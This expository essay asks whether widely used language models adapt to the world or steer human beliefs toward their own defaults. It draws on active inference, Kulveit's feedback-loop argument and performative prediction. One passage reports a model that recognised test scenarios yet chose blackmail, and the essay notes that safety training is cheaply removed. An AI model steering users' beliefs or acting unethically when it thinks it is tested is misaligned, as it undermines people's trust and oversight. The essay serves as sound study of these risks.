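# Whether capable AI models will adapt to the world or steer it toward their own worldview

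## What it means for a model to adapt to the world or steer it

Large language models are programs that learn from large collections of text and then produce text, such as answers, summaries, plans and computer code. They learn from descriptions of the world, but what they write also changes the world a little, because people read it, repeat it and act on it. So when a model's account of something differs from what people think or do, developers can reduce the difference by training a model that fits the world better, but the difference also shrinks if people move toward the account the model already gives.

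Many doctors describe addiction as a chronic disease of the brain, while some psychologists describe it as a habit that people learn and can unlearn. Suppose that a popular model gives the disease explanation whenever a user asks what addiction is. Millions of people read it, students and journalists repeat it in essays and articles, and a year later a developer collects the web again and trains the next model on it. The new model predicts this text very well. Its accuracy score would look the same whether it had learned how people understand addiction or its predecessor had led people to write the sentences that a model of this kind would have predicted anyway.

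The addiction case is invented, but its outline comes from Kulveit and Hadshar's *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (2023). In their example, a model explains a mathematical formula well, the explanation spreads from chats into papers and blogs, and the next training run reinforces the computation that produced it. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) developed the idea into a general argument about systems that reduce prediction error.

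### How developers make a language model

A language model is first trained to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes the prediction error, called the loss, which equals −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.61 if it was 1%. After each batch of text, the program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. The loss doesn't measure whether the text is true, so a model lowers its loss on a page about the flat earth by predicting what flat-earthers write.

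This first stage, pretraining, takes an enormous amount of text. For GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens. They include web pages crawled between roughly March 2013 and May 2026, and the newest data of any kind dates from 6 August 2026, four weeks before release. Chatbots were common only in the last few years of that crawl.

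A pretrained model only continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Meta's procedure for its Llama 3.1 models is fairly typical. Engineers first train the model on example answers. They then have it write several answers to the same request, score them with a second model that has learned from people's preferences, and train on the best. Finally, they adjust the model's weights directly to favour answers that people preferred over others. Developers also decide what the assistant should be like. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, post-training aimed to make the model's behaviour match the values in a written document, Claude's constitution, and paid workers helped by choosing between answers.

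A model's built-in knowledge stops growing when training ends. Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of May 2026. Many assistants can now partly make up for this by searching the web as they answer. The software adds the pages it finds to the model's input, so the answer can reflect that day's news. But searching doesn't change the model's weights. A model can drop an outdated claim in one conversation because a search result contradicts it, then repeat the claim to the next user whose question doesn't trigger a search. A model can therefore change within a conversation or between training runs, but only the change between runs lasts.

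### What "worldview" means for such a system

A model's worldview is the set of factual claims, value judgements and framings that it gives by default, across many users and prompts. This definition describes only the model's output and leaves open whether anything inside the model counts as a belief, which philosophers dispute. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, or whether such talk is "at best an elaborate metaphor". Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the terms quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

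Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, use a functional test of belief, under which a model believes something to the extent that treating it as a believer helps explain and predict its behaviour. They gave eight models from six companies a survey of 42 questions with 119 possible positions, on matters such as human nature, morality and the purpose of life. The models agreed on about half of the positions. For instance, all eight described the social and political order as unjust and favoured harmony with nature. They disagreed on others, such as collectivism, which only two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, endorsed.

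The words "by default" in the definition matter because the models' answers change with the prompt. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues told the models that they were tax accountants who help clients evade taxes, many positions shifted, especially moral and social ones. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and care shifted more than half of all positions. A claim that a model makes only when a user has asked for a certain character should be attributed to that character rather than to the model's worldview.

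A model's worldview can also differ from the average of its training text. In a separate questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B scored within or just below the human range on every scale. The post-trained version, built from the same weights, scored clearly lower on good, safe and alive. The result is weak evidence about models in general, because it covers only one pair of models and the human norms come from a self-selected and mostly American sample. But it does show how a model can come to differ from the people whose writing it learned from. Even a model that matched the average exactly could shift the views of the many readers who are far from it.

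### Direction of fit

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished two ways to close such a gap. She described a man who goes shopping with a list and a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If all goes well, the two lists contain the same words. According to Thompson's entry on Anscombe in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (1998), the detective corrects a mismatch by changing his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they should match the world, while desires are like the shopper's because a person who has one tries to make the world match it.

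Attempts to turn this picture into a definition of belief and desire have met objections. On Michael Smith's definition, the best known, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not p, while a desire that p tends to survive and to dispose the person to bring p about. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, give counterexamples. Nicole is sure that God exists, and her belief survives even though she admits that the existence of evil makes it look otherwise. Sue supports a football team only until it starts losing, so she has a real desire that does not survive the facts.

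Both examples carry over to models. Repeating a claim against the evidence doesn't show that a model wants anything, and a claim that the model eventually drops may already have affected readers. It is therefore safer to classify the changes than the model's inner states. A mismatch between model and world can shrink because the model changes, which is adapting, or because the world, including people's beliefs, changes toward the model, which is steering. Sobel and Copp distinguish a descriptive reading of direction of fit, about which side does change, from a normative one, about which side ought to. Adapting and steering are descriptive terms here.

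A hypothetical example shows why we cannot use the loss to tell whether a model has adapted or steered. Suppose people complete the sentence "Addiction is a…" with "disease" half of the time and "habit" the other half, while the model gives "disease" 80% and "habit" 20%. Its average loss on that word is 0.92. The lowest possible loss on such text is 0.69, and the excess comes from the mismatch between the model and the writers. If the developer retrains the model to give each word 50%, the excess disappears because the model has adapted. If the model stays the same and its influence leads people to write "disease" 80% of the time, the excess also disappears, but the model has steered. The total loss is even lower after steering, at 0.50, because the writers have become easier to predict.

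Real cases would probably be mixtures. If text and model meet at 65%, each has covered half the distance. But attributing the change in the text to the model requires knowing what people would have written without it. Medical schools may have been spreading the disease account all along and caused the whole rise from 50% to 65%. The training data alone therefore can't answer the opening question about addiction. Answering it requires a comparison, for example between similar people who did and did not use the model.

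### How outputs reach the world

In the podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan raised direction of fit by asking how any theory could treat perceiving and acting as the same process, given that eyes should report the world and hands should change it. Kulveit replied that most of the machinery could be shared and that the difference lies at the boundary, where a muscle, unlike a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can contract to match a prediction. For a language model, the comparable question is what its output is connected to. An actuator is anything that turns that output into a change in the world, such as a robot arm or a reader.

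Kulveit and colleagues list four routes by which a model's output can change the world and, through it, the text that later models learn from:

- People publish model-written text on the web. A health site that posts the disease explanation word for word has altered the next crawl, even if no visitor ever reads the page.
- People ask for plans and carry them out. A school asks for an addiction-prevention programme, receives one built on the disease account, and runs it.
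- Other software takes the output as its input. An insurer's program might ask a model to sort claims into medical and non-medical ones and then pay accordingly.
- People pick up concepts. Someone who learned the word "addiction" from a chatbot will use it that way in conversations and articles in which no model takes part.

The paper names these routes but doesn't measure them, and each would be evidence of something different. A rise in published model text can improve the next model's score without any change in public opinion. The concept route is the slowest and the hardest to trace, since the person who passes on the explanation may have forgotten where it came from. It could also be the broadest. Kulveit and Hadshar suggest that wide use of models in education might lead humanity to converge on roughly one set of concepts.

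Some model output goes straight into training later models without passing through the outside world. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to write synthetic training data for GPT-6 Astra, and Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reported the company's statement that other models played a significant role in supervising the training. A new model that learns the disease explanation this way has inherited it. This is not steering, since nobody's mind has changed, and it is hardly adapting either, since the model has learned nothing new about the world. But inheritance can keep a worldview in place for a long time, giving each generation of models another chance to spread it.

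### Three questions that people run together

People discussing AI influence often conflate three claims, though each can be true without the next: that models change what people believe, that they change it in one direction, and that nothing then corrects the models.

One reader might think it 30% likely that addiction is a disease, and another 70%. A strongly sycophantic model, one that tends to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, might move them to 20% and 80%, leaving their average at 50%. A model that gives everyone the disease account might move them to 40% and 72%. They move less in total, but their average rises to 56%, and over millions of readers a shift like that could change how a society talks about addiction. Measuring only how far people move would make the sycophantic model look more influential, and wouldn't show that the other model steers readers toward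 one view.

Tests of a model's answers can also miss whether it steers users toward a particular view. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, in which each pair asks for the same thing from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 5.5, without added instructions, scored 97.9% for treating both sides with similar depth and quality. This is good evidence of how the model treats users who already take a side, but much weaker evidence of how it treats a user who asks what a word means and gets one framing of it. The same model scored 41.4% for acknowledging other points of view.

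Whether the world corrects the model depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose that clinical trials come to favour the habit account. The model will be corrected only if researchers publish the results, the developer's crawl includes enough of them, and post-training does not push the model back to its earlier answer. Sobel and Copp make a similar point about people, that contrary facts do not reliably affect a belief until the person takes them in. A model takes facts in when they appear in its training data or in the text it is given. Correction can fail even then, because some predictions help to bring about what they predict, and because a population can reach lock-in, where a dominant belief no longer changes in response to contrary evidence.

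Steering does not require anyone to want the outcome. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* states that the feedback does not depend on the model being an agent or having intentions, and the people in the addiction case need not intend it either. The developer wanted a clear answer, the student wanted to finish an essay, and the journalist needed a definition by six o'clock. A company or government could also train a model to spread a view on purpose, and that would be steering too.

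Steering is not always harmful. If the disease account of addiction is right, the model has helped readers who used to think of addiction as weakness of character. If it is wrong, the model has spread an error, and its successor's falling loss will look like progress. Adapting can also go badly. If a developer retrains a model on a web full of some new conspiracy theory without filtering any of it out, the model will adapt to the conspiracy theory.

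## The argument from prediction error

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both serve to reduce the gap between what a brain predicts and what it senses. Karl Friston and other neuroscientists developed it to explain living things. In 2023, Kulveit and his co-authors argued that if the theory also fits language models, we should expect them to steer the world by default, even when no developer intends it.

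### One formula for perception and action

In his interview with Filan, Kulveit explained the theory with a cup of tea. A person expects to be holding a cup within a few seconds, but the hand is still empty. The person can give up the expectation or pick up the cup, and the prediction error falls either way. The theory measures this error with a quantity called variational free energy:

F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

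Here o is an observation, such as what the hand feels, and s is the state of the world that produced it, such as whether the hand holds a cup. The brain's model p gives a probability to each combination of the two, and q is the brain's current belief about s. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* calls the two terms divergence and surprise. The divergence is the distance between the current belief and the belief that the model would justify after this observation. The surprise, or surprisal, is high when the model gave the observation a low probability.

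As an invented example, suppose the brain gives 90% to the cup being in the hand, and touch reports correctly 95% of the time whether the cup is there or not. The model then gives 86% to feeling a cup and 14% to feeling nothing. The hand feels nothing. F is about 2.7, of which 0.7 is divergence and 2.0 is surprisal. Perception can remove the 0.7 by lowering the belief from 90% to 32%, but no further change of belief helps, because feeling nothing is still an unlikely observation on this model. Picking up the cup replaces it with a likely observation, and F falls to about 0.2. (Action changes the divergence too, since a new observation justifies a new belief. But while the model p stays the same, only action can lower the surprisal.)

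On Kulveit's account, the brain moves the hand by inferring what position the muscles would most likely be in if the hand were about to hold a cup, and the muscles then move to that position. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) likewise describes actions as fulfilling predictions of future sensations.

Kulveit told Filan that the claim about perception is fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists and the claim about action less so. He compared the state of the mathematics to that of quantum physics in the 1920s. Friston's free energy principle extends the idea to all living things, but the argument about language models doesn't need that extension. Kenny treats perception and action together by minimizing a single divergence, without appealing to the principle.

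### From a brain to a language model

A language model's loss on a token, −ln p, has the same form as the surprisal, with the next token as the observation and the preceding text as its context. *Novelty or Surprise?* notes that computational linguists call this quantity lexical surprisal. Pretraining then corresponds to perception in the theory, because it reduces the surprisal by changing the weights while the text stays the same.

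The match is only approximate, because ordinary pretraining changes the weights, and so changes p itself, rather than computing a separate belief q about hidden states and comparing it with the right one. In the tea example, changing p would mean learning over months that cups are seldom within reach. Active inference can accommodate this, because its proponents treat learning as slow inference about the model's own parameters.

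*The two conceptions of active inference* points out that people use the name both for a way of building an intelligent system and for a theory of what agents are. A more important mismatch is that language models are not built in the first way, since nothing in next-token training chooses an output for its expected effect on future loss. The argument therefore rests on the theory of agents, which Kulveit and colleagues take to apply to many kinds of computation.

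The success of language models offers some support for applying active inference to them. Active inference implies that a system with enough capacity can learn a rich picture of the world just by reducing prediction error. Critics who called language models "stochastic parrots" expected such training to hit a low ceiling, and they were wrong. However, the view of language models as simulators, which doesn't include action, made the same prediction as active inference, so we can't tell from this success whether the theory's claims about action also apply.

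### The steps of the argument

The April 2023 post *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* gives a confidence level for each of its main parts. The paper that followed in November makes largely the same argument.

The post's most confident claim, labeled "Confident, borderline obvious", is that a model's outputs are actions. In the paper's terms, outputs are the "action states" of a Markov blanket, the statistical boundary between a system and its surroundings, and every token in a conversation with a user is a micro-action. Kulveit and colleagues add that a system without a tangible body can still be physically situated, because it interacts with the rest of the universe. It is hard to dispute that outputs have effects, but this is a broad use of "action", since a thermometer on a kitchen wall also changes what people wear. To resemble an active inference agent, the system must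 also register the effects of its outputs.

The next part of the post, marked "Moderately confident", addresses this. In 2023 the loop between action and perception was mostly open, because developers trained a new generation about once a year on old text. The post predicted that developers would close the loop because a model that learns from fresh data is more useful, and they now train on much more recent text than they did then. The paper adds the condition that successive models must be similar enough for a later one to identify with the earlier one whose effects it finds in its data.

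The post labels its account of what would follow from a closed loop "Speculative". One predicted consequence is greater self-awareness. Kulveit asked Filan to imagine someone who sees the world only through the feeds of hundreds of security cameras in a large building. The quickest way for that person to find themselves on the screens is to wave a hand. By the same logic, a model that observes the results of its own outputs would learn which parts of the world it causes. Filan answered that the person could also look for the desk with all the monitors. Kulveit agreed that such clues would work, but thought them slower and less reliable. As early evidence, he mentioned that many models from other companies called themselves ChatGPT, which he attributed to the amount of text about ChatGPT on the web. This shows that text about models reaches other models, but what those models had learned about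 themselves was false.

The other predicted consequence is that models' beliefs will "pull" the world toward them. The post argues that as the loop tightens, training can also select computations that achieve "loss minimization channelled through the world".

### Why the argument needs no goal

The training program selects what to strengthen in the new model without any information about why the text reads as it does. In the addiction case, it strengthens whatever predicts the disease explanation, whether or not an earlier model helped spread that explanation. No part of this process has to compare a world with the earlier model's influence to one without it, so no part has to want that influence.

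This reasoning supports the modest claim that once a view has spread, the next model will learn and repeat it more easily. The post also makes a stronger claim, that the next round of training will select computations because they succeeded in pulling the world of words in their direction. This would require training to favour influential computations over equally accurate ones without influence, and whether gradient descent can do that is a separate question. The modest claim is enough to describe what happens as steering. The paper's use of the word "drive" for a tendency to modify the world requires the stronger claim, unless "drive" is only a convenient description from outside.

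Kulveit may intend the second reading. He told Filan that he calls a system an agent when the shortest way to describe it is by what it is trying to do, as when we say that a cat is chasing a mouse. A loop of models and readers could fit that definition even if no single model had a plan.

### The pull in both directions

The post ends by recommending that we treat the model and the world as one dynamical system, in which some feedback pulls the model toward the world and some pulls the world toward the model. The following arithmetic uses invented numbers to illustrate how such a system behaves.

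Let a model's view of some question be a number between 0 and 1, and let the average view in the world be another. In each round the model closes a share a of the gap between them and the world closes a share b:

new model = model − a × (model − world)

new world = world + b × (model − world)

Both updates use the gap at the start of the round, and as long as a + b is below 1, the gap shrinks steadily to zero. The world makes b/(a+b) of the total movement. If the model starts at 0.8 and the world at 0.4, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the world makes a quarter of the movement and they meet at 0.5. If the model moves less, with a = 0.02 and b unchanged, they meet at 0.73. Readers are equally impressionable in both cases, and they end up much closer to the model's starting position in the second only because the model moves less.

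The two sides also converge more slowly with the stubborn model, taking about 18 rounds to close 90% of the gap, compared with 5 when a = 0.3. If each round is a yearly generation of models, much else will change people's views in the meantime.

Evidence also pulls the world toward a value r, with strength c in every round. If the model adapts to the world at all (a > 0), both end at r. If it doesn't adapt (a = 0), the model stays at 0.8 and pulls the world toward that value with strength b, so the world settles at (b × 0.8 + c × r)/(b + c). With r = 0.2 and b = c = 0.1, the world settles at 0.5, which is further from the evidence than its starting value of 0.4.

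Even when a is above zero, a model that corrects itself very slowly can do as much harm, for decades, as one that never does. With a = 0.02 and the other numbers unchanged, the world first moves away from the evidence, rising from 0.4 to 0.47 over ten rounds, and does not get back below 0.4 until round 46.

The idea that an agent and its environment adjust to each other predates the argument about language models. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues, 2018) treats learning and niche construction as two ends of one scale. A malleable agent learns when its environment is rigid, while a rigid agent makes a compliant environment fit its expectations.

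A simulated agent crossed a grid of 64 squares toward a target. It could see only whether the square it stood on was open or closed, and it preferred open ones. Each visit made a square more likely to be open later, as walking wears a path through long grass. The agent and the grid each began with counts of imaginary past observations, and higher counts made them slower to change. For example, if the agent starts with counts of 1/8 for "open" and 1/8 for "closed", observing "open" once raises its expectation of "open" from 50% to 90%, but if it starts with 2 and 2, the same observation raises it only to 60%.

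On the rigid grid, the quick learner found the route that was already open. On a compliant grid, a slow learner kept taking the same direct line until it wore a shortcut, "without knowing it has done so". So an agent can reshape its surroundings without representing that it is doing so, much as the 2023 argument requires. But the simulation gives a reason to doubt that influence always helps a predictor. The quick learner did best, meaning it had the lowest free energy, on the rigid grid, which hardly responded to it. On the compliant grid it was often mildly surprised, because it kept changing what it was trying to predict.

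### The dark room and fixed priors

The simulated agent started with a target, but a system that only reduces prediction error has none. Critics of active inference have long asked why such a system wouldn't go into a dark room and stay there, where nothing would surprise it. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith restated this objection in a recent book. A review of the theory's main textbook, *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, quotes his version and disputes it.

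The usual reply is that surprise is always relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that most agents have prior beliefs, some of them innate, that make being shut in a dark room very surprising. A hungry animal expects to be fed, and there is no food in the dark room. Active inference theorists use the term "fixed prior" for an expectation of this kind that no evidence can change. Kulveit's example was body temperature. A person who gets cold puts on a sweater instead of learning to expect a cold body. Bruineberg and colleagues compare an agent without such expectations to a rigorous scientist, who acts to find out how the world works, and an agent with them to a crooked scientist, who changes the world until the expected results appear.

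The reply works less well for a pretrained language model. The model in the earlier example completes "Addiction is a…" with "disease" 80% of the time, and its loss was 0.50 once writers did the same. If every writer used "disease", its loss would fall to 0.22 without any change to the model. Its loss is therefore lowest in a world more uniform than its own predictions. If the model can also change, a web where everyone writes "disease" is no better for it than one where everyone writes "habit", because it can learn either and reach a loss of zero.

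So a pure predictor would benefit from a more predictable world, whichever view prevailed. Kulveit similarly told Filan that active inference systems in general would, by default, explore a little and then try to make their environment more predictable. A model's starting point could still affect which view prevails, since text that already leans toward "disease" needs less change to become uniform in that direction. But enough evidence would eventually overcome that leaning, as it does for the model with a = 0.02. A model would hold its view against any amount of evidence only if its prior were fixed, as it is when a = 0.

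Commenting on the 2023 post, the pseudonymous writer janus, whose essay had popularized the idea of language models as simulators, took up this gap in the argument. Janus agreed that a predictor whose outputs affect its own inputs can reduce its error by changing the world, but added that an active inference agent that looks after its own interests must also have something like an optimism bias, so that it predicts good futures and then acts to bring them about. Janus was unsure where that bias comes from in animals. A language model put into a closed loop without one would presumably make the world more predictable, in a direction quite unlike anything humans or animals aim for. Janus then proposed giving the model the expectation that everything will turn out well by human values, closing the loop, and relying on prediction for most of the rest, but acknowledged that specifying those values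 still requires solving the whole alignment problem.

Kulveit replied that evolution probably fixed expectations about signals from inside the body, such as not being hungry, and that people learn their other expectations from these. Someone who must stay warm and dry comes to expect to wear a waterproof jacket in the rain, and this expectation is partly a belief and partly a wish. He also guessed that an aligned assistant would in some sense care about the user's predictions coming true.

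"Optimism" may be a misleading name for what is missing, though. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects to using the word for wishful expectation, because people can wish for pessimistic outcomes. A fixed prior can have any content, so if a developer managed to give a model one, the model would pull the world toward whatever the developer had put there, including the developer's mistakes.

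### Filan's objections

Filan asked Kulveit whether language models have fixed priors, since a model that has only learned to predict text appears to lack them. Kulveit said this was basically correct. He said a pretrained model might move reality a little closer to what it had learned, but it has nothing like the fixed expectation of having a warm body. He thought post-training could supply such an expectation, because it gives the model implicit beliefs about what a helpful assistant would write, and those beliefs determine the tokens it produces. He connected this to the common worry that language models will impose their creators' politics on society.

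Filan then pointed out that anyone with access to a very large model's weights could undo its safety training for under a hundred dollars. He said it would be surprising if something so cheap to instil and remove were fundamental to how the model behaves. Kulveit largely conceded the point. In a human, the fixed priors are present from birth and shape everything learned afterwards. Post-training instead patches a predictor that has already learned most of what it knows, so its effect is probably much shallower.

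The concession matters for the analogy with brains, but less for whether models will steer the world. Most users of a commercial assistant can't retrain it, so a belief that a specialist could remove in an afternoon may still reach all of them. A developer can also train the next model toward the same answer. The view would then persist across generations because the company's instructions hadn't changed, even if each model held it only weakly. Finding out how firmly models hold their views will take experiments.

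Filan also objected that the loop is already closed. A model produces a token, the software adds it to the input, and the model predicts the next token from the longer text, so in a sense it acts and then perceives the result. Kulveit agreed that this is a closed loop, but compared it to short-term memory that isn't stored. The loop doesn't change the weights, and most of what a model knows comes from pretraining on text it had no part in producing. He suspected that a system that learns cause and effect only by observing will later have trouble understanding its own causal role.

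Kulveit and colleagues give an example of that difficulty. A language model does not distinguish the tokens it wrote from those it received, which they compare to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people experience their own movements as someone else's. If a model invents an expert early in an answer, that expert becomes part of the evidence for the rest of it. The error inside the text may go down while the answer moves further from the truth, which is a small version of the dark room problem. But a conversation also includes a person, and the model's questions and answers can shape that person's replies, so the loop within a conversation already reaches a small part of the world.

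### Does a model need a stake in the world?

Some leading proponents of active inference doubt that the theory applies to language models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Giovanni Pezzulo and co-authors object that living things learn by acting on their surroundings for a purpose, which grounds meaning in experience and gives them a sense that things matter. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this difference between living things and models may mostly disappear once models learn from the results of their outputs.

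Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, describe the training of current generative AI as largely passive. A model doesn't choose what to read or ignore, and it has no body whose inner state signals what is good or bad for it. They allow that agency might be unnecessary if the data were large and varied enough. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) also distinguishes agents with a closed loop of perception and action from "offline" systems with no embodied interaction.

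If they are right, the analogy gives little reason to expect models to have a drive like an animal's. The modest claim about steering still holds, because millions of people can repeat a model's explanation of addiction even if the model doesn't understand addiction or have any stake in it.

Pezzulo and colleagues also describe how the world could move toward models without any influence on people's beliefs. If AI systems cope badly with disorder, people might redesign homes, factories and roads to suit them, and might even change how they communicate to fit what the systems handle reliably. Someone who learns to phrase every request in the form a chatbot answers best has already adapted a little to the model for convenience.

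### Models that predict themselves

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a post from July 2026, tries to define actions and goals for a system that only predicts. It defines actions as beliefs that are more likely to come true when the predictor believes them. "I grab that glass of water" is an action because, in a working body, believing it makes it happen. Goals are beliefs that the predictor considers probable and whose truth depends on its actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal. "The sun will rise" is not a goal, because it will happen whatever the person does, and neither is "I will freeze", which the person could bring about but does not expect.

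The basic definition of an action is too broad, since it includes any belief that becomes more likely to come true when a person holds it, such as "I will be hydrated". The post therefore counts only the smallest set of such beliefs through which the predictor controls its actuator. Long-term goals need a further explanation, because few Olympic medallists expected a medal as children. The post suggests that a lasting drive is a bias toward a belief, strong enough that beliefs about diet and training adjust to it instead of the other way round. Such a bias is very close to a fixed prior. The post leaves a full mathematical model for later work.

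Its main example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that sometimes recognized a scenario as an artificial test and still chose the unethical option, about 25% of the time according to the post. The post argues that a system with a stable preference about how it appears to its testers should not do this, whereas a predictor would continue the story in whatever way seemed most coherent. In one case the model wrote in its reasoning that blackmail "perfectly fits the scenario". The post's interpretation is plausible, but post-training could also have taught the model that bad behaviour is acceptable in a puzzle or game, and the example alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

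The definition is useful for thinking about steering because it shows what a model would have to know for its influence to count as action. Suppose a model predicts that most people will soon call addiction a disease, and gives that answer to millions of users, some of whom adopt the word. The prediction has helped to make itself true. This is an action on the self-predictor account only if the model has learned that its own predictions have this effect. The 2023 argument doesn't require the model to know this, and those users' vocabulary has changed either way.

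## Predictions that change what they predict

Long before language models existed, social scientists worried about predictions that help make themselves true. In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton described a healthy bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is running out of money and rush to withdraw their savings. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that starts out false and becomes true because people act on it. Acting on a prediction can also make it false. If a traffic service forecasts that a road will be empty, enough drivers may switch to it to cause a jam.

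The economist Oskar Morgenstern had concluded in 1928 that such reactions made reliable economic forecasting impossible. A forecast with enough authority and reach would change what businesses and investors did, and so change the economy it was about. If Morgenstern was right, a widely used model could never accurately predict what its users will do.

### Whether a published forecast can be right

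Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered Morgenstern with a mathematical argument about prices, and Herbert Simon published a similar one about election forecasts in the same year. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version. Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast p of a candidate's vote share. Some voters then join the leading side, others rally to the trailing one, and the candidate wins the share f(p). The forecast comes true if f(p) = p, and such a p is called a fixed point. At a forecast of 0 the result can't be lower than the forecast, and at a forecast of 1 it can't be higher. So if f is continuous, meaning that the result never jumps when the forecast changes slightly, the result must equal the forecast for at least one p from 0 to 1.

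Reactions to a forecast can change abruptly, though. Suppose all drivers take the coast road when the forecast chance of a jam is below 50% and avoid it otherwise. Any forecast below 50% then causes a jam and any other forecast prevents one, so no single forecast is right. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasters who may randomise can still efficiently find predictions that pass a chosen set of accuracy tests. A forecaster for the coast road could choose at random between announcing 49% and 51%. Jams would then occur about half the time and the forecasts would be right on average, though each one would mislead the drivers who read it.

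Finding a fixed point is also harder than proving that one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model the forecaster has to know exactly how people react, including how much they believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy a correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

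### Retraining until nothing changes

Machine-learning developers usually deploy a model, collect new data and train again, rather than trying to work out the reaction in advance. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues asked where this retraining leads when the model influences the data. In their opening example, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

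Let θ stand for the model's weights and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once that model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues call D the distribution map. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a data point z, its average loss after deployment, the performative risk, is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The weights appear twice in this formula, because they determine both the predictions and the data.

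A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest possible loss on the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if its performative risk, meaning its loss on the data it produces, is lower than any other model's. A stable model is not always optimal, as a coin-flip example in Perdomo and colleagues' paper shows. To put numbers on that example, suppose a model gives one group a 50% + θ chance of some outcome and a second, equally large group 50% − θ, while the true chances are 50% ± (10% + 0.2θ). The stable model has θ = 12.5%, and both of its forecasts are correct. The optimal model has θ = 16.7%, so it gives the first group a 66.7% chance although the outcome occurs in only 63.3% of cases. Its exaggerated forecasts push the groups further apart, which makes outcomes easier to predict and lowers the loss slightly more than the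 forecast errors raise it.

Retraining doesn't look for the optimal model. It looks for the best fit to the latest data, and Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how much the data can shift when the model changes, so the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between the two models. The curvature γ describes how sharply the loss rises as a model moves away from its best setting, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change with the data. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If ε is too large, retraining may never settle. On the coast road, the forecast would alternate forever between a 100% and a 0% chance of a jam.

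The weights of a large neural network don't meet the curvature condition. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that later work weakened the condition by measuring sensitivity in the model's predictions instead of its weights, but this still gives no guarantee for any actual chatbot. The theory is more useful for identifying possible outcomes than for forecasting.

### Two populations with accurate forecasts

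Suppose that a model forecasts the share p of people who will call addiction a disease, and that it also gives "disease" as its own answer with probability p. In the first population, 60% of people never consult the model, and half of them say "disease". The other 40% ask the model once and repeat its answer. The share who say "disease" is then

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

In the second population, everyone asks the model three times and adopts the majority answer. The chance that at least two of the three answers are "disease" is

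f(p) = 3p² − 2p³

After each round the developer retrains the model on what people said, so the new p is the old f(p).

| Round | First population, start at 0.20 | Second population, start at 0.45 | Second population, start at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.380 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.452 | 0.389 | 0.611 |
| 3 | 0.481 | 0.336 | 0.664 |
| 4 | 0.492 | 0.263 | 0.737 |
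| 8 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The first population reacts with a slope of 0.4, so each round removes 60% of the remaining distance to 0.5. A model that started at 0.9 would also end at 0.5, so its initial view has no lasting effect. It has adapted to the people who don't consult it. The second population has fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1, but its slope at 0.5 is 1.5, so retraining moves the model away from 0.5. A small initial difference, which could come from an accident of the first training set, determines whether everyone or nobody ends up saying "disease".

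Yet the final forecast is accurate every time, in the first population, where the model adapted, and in the second, where it steered. So accuracy after deployment, like the loss, doesn't show whether a model adapted or steered.

Being accurate on average doesn't even show that a forecast is useful. In the second population, a constant forecast of 0.5 would be perfectly accurate on average, but its squared error would be 0.25, the highest of any constant forecast there. A constant forecast of 0 or 1 would have no error. Perdomo proved a general version of this result, in which a predictor passes every calibration test but explains none of the variation in outcomes.

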